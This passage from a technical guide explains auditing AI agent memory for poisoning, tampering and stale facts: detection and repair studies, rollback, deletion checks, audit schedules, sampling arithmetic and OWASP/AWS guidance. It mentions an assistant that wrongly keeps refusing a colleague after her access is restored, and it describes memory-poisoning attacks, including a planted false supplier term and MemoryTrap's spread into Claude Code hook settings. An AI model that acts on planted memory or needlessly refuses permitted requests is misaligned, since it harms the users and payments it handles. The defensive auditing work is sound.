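| Questions, DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 87.3% | 69.2% | 78.3% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% | 67.7% | 0% |
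| Shopping, DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% | 0% |

Neither score was sufficient alone. On the question test with GPT-4o, the attack still succeeded 32% of the time when the program used only influence and 46% when it used only anomaly. Changing the weight from 0.6 to 0.4 raised the success rate to 34%, and changing it to 0.8 raised it to 29%. The 0.6 weight was the best of the four that Tan and colleagues tried on these same tests, so the zero success rates are probably optimistic for a different store.

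In the main tests, planted records made up 20% of the store for questions and 15% for shopping. The method broke down suddenly beyond that. With GPT-4o, 60% of attacks on questions succeeded after the audit when the planted share was 25%, and 90% when it was half. In shopping, a share of 24% left 86.7% working, about the same as with no audit. Once planted records support one another, removing one changes little and the genuine records begin to look like the anomalies. (The results for DeepSeek-V3 at 20% are inconsistent, with 10% of attacks remaining in the main comparison and none in the test of different shares.)

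Planted entries can be a small share of a large store but a large share of what a search returns. Ten planted entries among 10,000 are only 0.1% of the store, but if four of the twelve entries about one supplier are false, a search on that supplier's terms returns a high proportion of false entries. Tan and colleagues did not test this case.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. The harm test also checked for the attack's exact outcome, such as a purchase of the targeted product, whereas an auditor may know only that something went wrong. MemAudit did less well in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which adapted it as a baseline for repairing 150 failed tasks. The faulty memories included planted facts, out-of-date facts and facts about the wrong user. The adapted version removed 31.1% of them and corrected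 32.0% of the answers, even with access to the benchmark's own scoring.

### Cleaning up what came from a false entry

Suppose the audit identifies the note "supplier gives 10 days". By then the assistant may have stored a due date, a payment plan and a general rule to pay this supplier within two weeks, all based on that note. Deleting the note leaves all three in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment called SkillJack, in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through a learned skill survived the deletion of the original poisoned records.

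Ordinary memory products do little about this. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted, corrected or replaced source entries in six systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected entries stayed available to the agent. Their own method uses the lineage graph and works in this order:

1. Withdraw the faulty entry and everything derived from it, so that the agent cannot read any of it during the repair.
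2. Rebuild each derived entry from sources that are still valid.
3. Test the rebuilt entry.
4. Return it to service only if it passes and every rebuilt entry it depends on has also returned.

Rebuilding entries takes model calls, so the program chooses the set with the highest total of value − λ × cost, where λ is the weight given to cost. After corrections in one benchmark, it restored 45.1% of the entries it considered repairable, at 57% of the cost of attempting them all, which restored 48.8%. After deletions in another, it restored only 5.1%, because most derived entries could not be recomputed without the deleted source. Withdrawing everything first is safe only if the lineage graph is complete, and the agent may permanently lose much of its derived memory. If links are missing, the auditor should suspect every fact written while the false note was in the context window.

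Some derived entries have other support and should stay. Wang and colleagues keep an entry if at least one unaffected source supports it. This rule is lenient because the source need not support the whole entry. A plan to "pay €9,000 on 11 June" could be kept because the invoice confirms the amount, even though the date came from the false note. For payments, each value needs its own unaffected source.

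Repair may also require the agent to repeat a step. In one case, a false memory gave a shop's price as $88.67 when it was really $63.99, so the agent recommended a more expensive shop. Every method that did not re-query the shops' prices gave the wrong answer, including those that deleted the false price.

Their method corrected 85.3% of the 150 answers. Asking a model to plan the repair corrected 77.3%, and wiping the memory corrected 40.7%. But when they loaded the repaired store into a new session and repeated the request, 26.6% of the corrected answers were wrong again. The rate was 78.1% for out-of-date facts, which is a serious weakness for an assistant whose facts change with every new contract. Repeating nearly every step of the original task cut the overall rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls instead of 5.7. The test provides less evidence about derived memories, since 141 of the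 143 it checked had other support and the method quarantined none.

### Rolling back the whole store

The alternative is to restore the memory to its state before the false entry. *ChronoMem*, published in July 2026, saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and keeps a pointer to the current version. A rollback loads an earlier snapshot, moves the pointer to it and deletes the later versions, so the agent then reads only the restored memory.

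Answering from a restored snapshot works better than telling a model to ignore what it has learned since. In tests on long conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, answers based on the snapshot scored 36.1%, compared with 28.9% for plain retrieval and 2.3% when the model was told to disregard later information. The tests used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and did not include poisoned memories.

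A user can also describe the version they want, for example "go back to before the supplier changed its terms". The program ranked the right version first in only 20.5% of requests on one benchmark and 33.4% on another (the paper's text gives 39.4% for the second). An auditor should instead search the log for the write that introduced the false entry and give the number of the version before it.

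Before a rollback, the auditor also needs to save the later versions elsewhere, because they contain both evidence and genuine updates. The search index needs a separate check, since ChronoMem updates it after the rollback and does not guarantee that the update succeeds. Rolling back the memory does not reverse a payment the agent has already made. An old snapshot may also contain personal data that someone has since asked the company to erase, so Lin and colleagues require a restored memory to respect all later deletions and access changes.

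### Lost updates against remaining falsehoods

Suppose the store holds 500 good entries and 6 false ones, and the agent wrote 200 of the good ones after the first false one. Rolling the store back to before the first false entry removes all 6 but also loses those 200 good entries. A selective repair might remove 5 of the 6 false entries and lose 10 good ones.

PurgeBench, a benchmark described in *memorywire* (2026), combines these outcomes in one score:

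recovery = harmonic mean of (share of bad entries removed, share of good entries kept) × resistance to their return

If nothing returns in either case, the rollback scores 0.75 (from shares of 1.00 and 0.60) and the selective repair scores about 0.90 (from 0.83 and 0.98). The formula correctly gives zero both for doing nothing and for wiping the store, but it treats all entries as equally important. One remaining false payment term could do more damage than the loss of 50 preferences. A rollback can also be dangerous if it restores the details of another supplier's closed bank account.

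Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is unreliable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system. On average, the false content was gone in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but all the required good memories survived in only 62.5%. Both conditions held in 56.1% of cases on average, ranging from 21.2% to 93.3% across combinations. The lowest and highest combinations used the same memory system but different agents and models, so a vendor's result for one combination is weak evidence for how another will perform.

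Sometimes the right repair is to correct the memory. In one example, a document describes a temporary payment procedure that ends on 30 June, and the agent stores it without the date. Adding the date preserves a true record and stops the agent from using the procedure in July.

If only a few entries are false and their lineage is complete, selective repair loses less than restoring a snapshot. If false entries are numerous or the lineage has gaps, it is safer to restore the last clean snapshot and consolidate the genuine later events again. When the store dates every fact, the auditor can do this for one supplier without touching the others. In either case, a person should check payment terms and bank details before the assistant uses them.

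### Checking that a deletion took effect

Deleting a false entry should remove it from everything the agent can retrieve, but the auditor may keep a quarantined copy as evidence. When someone has asked the company to erase personal data, deletion should make it unreadable everywhere.

The first check is on the storage itself. Chen and colleagues compare the stored records before and after a deletion, and accept neither the agent's statement nor a successful delete call as proof. The search should cover the live records, the index, history tables, summaries, caches and backups, and look for meaning as well as exact text. In one of Ameur and colleagues' experiments, a small model writing the memories copied the exact secret into a derived memory for 14 of 35 secrets, but the topic for 22, so an exact-text search would have missed eight.

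The auditor next checks the agent's behaviour by asking about the deleted content directly, in paraphrase, through related subjects and over several turns. The auditor should also put the same questions to a copy of the agent from before the deletion, to confirm that they can detect the entry. Lin and colleagues describe a further control from AfterDeleteBench, an agent that never saw the content. If that agent also answers "10 days" in some runs, the same answer from the repaired agent does not show that the memory survived.

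No finite set of questions can prove that nothing remains. If none of 100 independent questions reveals the content, similar questions could still reveal it up to about 3% of the time, at 95% confidence, and other kinds of questions could reveal it more often. Ordinary search may also miss a surviving copy that could be retrieved another way. MemCut, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues cite, therefore also gives the surviving records directly to a model and tests whether it can reconstruct the content.

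Running agents can keep a deleted fact in a working summary or a plan and write it back to memory later. The auditor should restart them, run one full consolidation and repeat both checks. Finally, the auditor should rerun the original request with the repaired store. The assistant should schedule the 1 June invoice for 16 July and still pay the other suppliers on the right dates.

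## Planning an audit and judging its result

An audit plan should schedule most checks before the assistant acts, because an investigation triggered by a wrong payment starts after the money has gone. The plan should also name the person who responds when a check fails.

### When each check runs

For the purchasing assistant, a reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What runs | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
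| Every write | Check the writer's permission and the quoted source sentence, then sign and log the new version | Keep the entry out of use |
| Every read | Check the signature, the version's status and the reader's permission, and log the exact text that enters the context window | Leave the entry out and alert someone |
| Every hour | Send the event log's latest root to the outside party | Alert someone |
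| Every day | Compare snapshots of the fact store, rebuild it from the write log, and compare events with the bank's and mail server's records | Hold payments to the affected suppliers |
| Every month | Check a sample of facts against the events, and a sample of events against the facts | Correct the entry and look for similar mistakes |
| Every model change | Compare file hashes and repeat the fixed questions | Return to the approved version |
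| Every quarter | Insert known faults into a copy of the system and restore a snapshot there | Repair the check that missed them |
| After an incident | Freeze the store, replay the decision, repair the store and test again | Have a person approve each payment |

The daily checks should finish before that day's payments leave. If they run afterwards, they can only report a loss.

Write-time checks have to cover every route into the store. AWS lists validating only what arrives through the public interface as a common mistake, because tool results, messages from other agents and consolidated facts then go in unchecked. AWS also warns that keyword filters miss instructions in encoded text, which a model may still decode. Microsoft recommends checking again at read time that an entry is relevant and fresh, and treating memory as candidate context instead of established truth.

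Some signs of trouble should trigger an alarm between scheduled checks. AWS suggests alarms for attempts to read another user's or team's memory and for a burst of writes from one agent. Each alarm needs a named recipient, because one that is only logged is of little use.

### Who holds the keys and what the auditor can see

Nobody should be able to both change a record and produce the proof that it is intact. The consolidation step can request a signature for an entry from a key service, but cannot copy the key. The security team runs that service and has no write access to the database. The database administrators cannot access the signing keys or the account used to anchor the roots. When a person asks for erasure, someone outside both groups must approve destroying the encryption keys. The auditor needs only the public keys.

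The auditor also needs to read:

- the original events and every version of every fact, including closed and quarantined ones
- the logs of writes, deletions and retrieved text
- the anchored roots, directly from the outside party
- the bank's and mail server's records, directly from those systems
- the permissions in force, and when they changed
- the prompts, code, model files and settings that can influence the agent.

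Auditors can easily overlook an agent's settings. MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code's memory, began when a developer cloned a repository and approved installing a dependency. OWASP, a nonprofit that issues security guidance, reports in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) that the malicious text also reached the global configuration for hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points. An auditor who read only the memory files would have missed that copy. Version 2.1.50 of Claude Code blocked part of the attack by removing user memories from the system prompt.

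An auditor with this much access is also a privacy risk. The access should be read-only, recorded in its own log, and revoked when the audit ends.

### Faults, checks and what a pass leaves open

| Fault | Store | Check | Evidence needed | What a pass does not prove |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering with an entry | Event | Recompute the hashes and compare the root | Full log and the outside copy of the root | That the entry was true when the program wrote it |
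| Tampering with an entry | Fact | Check signatures and match each change to a source event | Public keys, snapshots, write log and events | That nobody misused a signing key or forged the source |
| Memory poisoning | Event | Confirm the claim through a contact already on file | Original message and independent contact details | That the sender's other messages are true |
| Memory poisoning | Fact | Trace the fact to its original source and that source's authority | Lineage, including everything in the context window | That the trusted source was honest |
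| Silent modification, including a missing event | Event | Check sequence numbers and compare with other systems' records | Bank and mail server logs | That no action bypassed all the logs |
| Silent modification | Fact | Rebuild the store from its write log and compare | Complete write log and the live store | That the logged changes were correct |
| Error in recording | Event | Compare the entry with the raw tool result or outside record | Tool result, bank and mail server logs | That the outside record is true |
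| Error, unsupported | Fact | Test whether the events entail the fact | Original text of all relevant events | That the events are true |
| Error, out of date | Fact | Start from events and look for facts that should have changed | Events and facts indexed by supplier number | That nothing changed outside the records, such as by phone |
| Any of these | Model weights | Compare file hashes and repeat fixed questions | Approved hashes and earlier answers | That the approved file was correct, or that untested facts are unchanged |

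### What 300 correct facts prove

Checking every fact against its events takes too long in a large store, so the monthly check uses a sample. Suppose the store holds 10,000 facts, and the auditor picks 300 at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is about (1 − p)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the sample leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

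So the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. That still allows for almost 100 wrong facts.

Now suppose an attacker has planted 10 of the 10,000. Each has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is about:

1 − 0.97^10 ≈ 0.26

The sample would therefore miss all ten entries about three times in four. The two results are consistent because those entries are only 0.1% of the store.

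| Facts checked, with no errors found | Error rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of including any of 10 planted entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 2,600 | 0.1% | 95% |

The auditor would have to check 9,500 facts to have a 95% chance of including a single planted entry. If there were ten planted entries and the auditor checked a fresh sample of 300 facts each month, it would take almost four months on average to draw the first one.

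A better way to look for planted entries is to check every fact an attacker would want to change. If 400 of the 10,000 are payment terms and bank details, the auditor should check all 400 and sample from the rest.

The arithmetic also assumes that the check detects every error in the sample. If it detects only 60% of them, 300 clean results put the error rate below 1.7% instead of 1%, and the chance of catching a planted entry falls from 26% to 17%. If the auditor finds errors, the report should give a range for the error rate. For example, three errors in 300 is a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%.

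An auditor can sample facts to estimate the share that are wrong, but the share of payments at risk can be very different. One wrong figure for the largest supplier could affect a tenth of the company's payments. To estimate the share of payments at risk, the auditor should sample payments and check the facts each one depends on.

### Testing the audit with inserted faults

An audit that finds nothing may mean that the store is sound or that the checks don't work. To find out which, a tester can insert known faults and count how many the checks catch. The test should run on a copy of the system with its real history and a dummy payment tool. The tester writes down every change, gives an outside party a hash of the list, and doesn't tell the people who run the checks.

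The list also needs harmless changes that look like faults, because otherwise a check that flags everything would get a perfect score.

| Inserted fault | Harmless change to mix in |
| --- | --- |
| An edit to an old event | An authorised erasure, correctly logged |
| A deleted final event | A day on which nothing happened |
| New terms typed straight into the database | New terms with a signature and a supporting email |
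| A fact based on an email that only asked a question | A true fact whose evidence is spread over two emails |
| A change of terms that never reached the fact store | An email that discusses terms but changes nothing |
| A summary that hides the web page it came from | A summary of the finance manager's message |
| An old version marked as current again | An approved return to the old terms |

The tester should report the detection rate separately for each kind of fault, since a good average can hide a kind that the checks never catch. If the checks catch all 30 faults of one kind, the detection rate for similar faults is above about 90%, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate above 95% at the same confidence requires catching 59 out of 59. If the checks raise no false alarms on 300 harmless changes, the false positive rate is below about 1%, again with 95% confidence.

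Published tests are often too small for such claims. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a benchmark for an open-source program that screens an agent's memory reads and writes. The program caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no alarm on 15 harmless samples, but with so few samples the true false positive rate could be as high as 18%. The four attack categories were prompt injection, changes to protected entries, leaked secrets and abnormal size, and none of them covers a plausible false fact such as "supplier gives 10 days".

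One of the three misses also shows why the copy needs real history. A text of 58,913 bytes passed because it was just under the 64-kilobyte limit. A second rule, which flags an entry that has grown tenfold, would probably have caught it in use, but the benchmark started each test with an empty memory, so there was no earlier version to compare. As of June 2026, the project had yet to run its planned tests against attackers who had read its rules.

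The tester should measure delay from when a fault is inserted to when someone could act on the alarm. With a daily check, a fault inserted at a random time goes unchecked for 12 hours on average and up to 24. Faults that nobody finds should count as lasting longer than the test, because leaving them out would make the audit look faster than it is. The tester should also count the payments the assistant would have made on false terms during the delay, because a finance manager can use that figure.

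### What AWS, OWASP and the EU ask for

AWS's stated aim is to check every memory read for tampering, validate every write path and keep an append-only version history. It describes five maturity levels. At level 1, memory is shared and unvalidated. Level 2 separates storage by user or session, and level 3 adds checks of important outputs against their sources. Level 4 adds signature checks on every read, and level 5 adds routine exercises that simulate poisoning. A company that pays suppliers automatically should aim for level 4 and also run the level 5 exercises.

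*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published in December 2025, lists memory and context poisoning as the sixth of ten risks for AI agents (ASI06). A longer OWASP guide, *Agentic AI* (2025), recommends recording the source of each memory update, validating the update before saving it, and keeping snapshots for rollback. It also recommends rechecking stored knowledge later, which would catch facts that have since become outdated.

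In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida compared his health-data assistant with the nine guidelines for ASI06. He found that it saved messages without scanning them and never expired old conversations, and he had not tested it with poisoned histories. It did follow the guideline against feeding an agent's output back into trusted memory, partly by not storing raw tool results. Leaving those results out gives an attacker fewer places to plant text, but it also prevents an auditor from checking what a tool returned. Following the guideline to expire unverified memory could also destroy evidence. In both cases, the builder can keep the records in the event store and stop the agent from retrieving them.

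Agent Memory Guard is OWASP's reference program for ASI06. OWASP says the program's hash check covers entries that should never change, such as a user ID. Payment terms change, so a company that installs the program still needs signed versions and source events for them.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime, but it does not prescribe hash chains or outside anchors. An assistant that pays suppliers would probably not be high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could be. The date the requirement starts to apply depends on the type of system and on any amendments, so a company should check the current consolidated text.

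### Verifiable Memory Governance

Lin and colleagues turned such demands into five testable requirements, called Verifiable Memory Governance, which they first published in April 2026 and revised in November. The auditor must first define which stores, copies and interfaces the claim covers.

| Requirement | What must hold | Proposed measure | Closest demand from AWS or OWASP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
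| Write authorisation | Every entry has an authenticated source that had permission to write it | Share of planted entries that survive, at a limited false positive rate | Both: validation before saving |
| Provenance visibility | An auditor can trace every entry to its original events | Share of entries traced | OWASP: source attribution and lineage |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries that the requester may read | Rate of leaks between users | Both: separate memory for each user or session |
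| Rollbackability | The system can restore an earlier state while respecting later deletions and access changes | Accuracy, coverage and speed of restoration | OWASP: snapshots and rollback |
| Verified forgetting | Probes expose deleted content with a probability of at most ε | Exposure after deletion | Both: limits on how long data stay |

The last row shows the largest difference. AWS's integrity guidance and OWASP's memory playbook limit retention, but neither includes a test to confirm that deleted content is gone. Lin and colleagues require the auditor to choose ε before testing, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the result.

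A store that holds nothing could meet most of these requirements, so Lin and colleagues add a condition on usefulness:

score with memory ≥ required minimum > score without memory

The tasks must depend on memory, and the agent must have the same tools in both runs.

They also propose testing access with three versions of one history. A colleague keeps access to a record in the first, loses it in the second, and loses and then regains it in the third. The second version can reveal a leak. The third can reveal an assistant that still refuses her because it remembers the earlier refusal.

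None of the five requirements concerns truth, so a stored entry that misstates its source could meet all five. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that acting on a stored value also calls for checking its factual basis. OWASP asks for checks of new and stored knowledge against trusted sources, so an auditor who uses the five requirements should add that check.

### What existing systems lack

Lin and colleagues compared the published 2025 designs of Mem0 and MemOS, but did not score any product against their requirements. Mem0's paper specified neither write authorisation nor a rollback procedure. MemOS described provenance and version records, access scopes, snapshots and rollback, but Lin and colleagues did not show that its provenance survives summarising or that deletions also remove derived copies. Most of the survey's authors work for MemTensor, which makes MemOS. Both products may have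 changed since.

Defences reportedly concentrate on retrieval, with less attention to provenance, spread between users and checks after deletion. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent provenance covered 71 works and found few reports of tamper-evident records. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tested the whole chain from source to action. The survey collected works by following citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed some. A buyer should still ask a vendor for test results on each link in that chain, because a high score for correct answers doesn't show whether an auditor could trace them.
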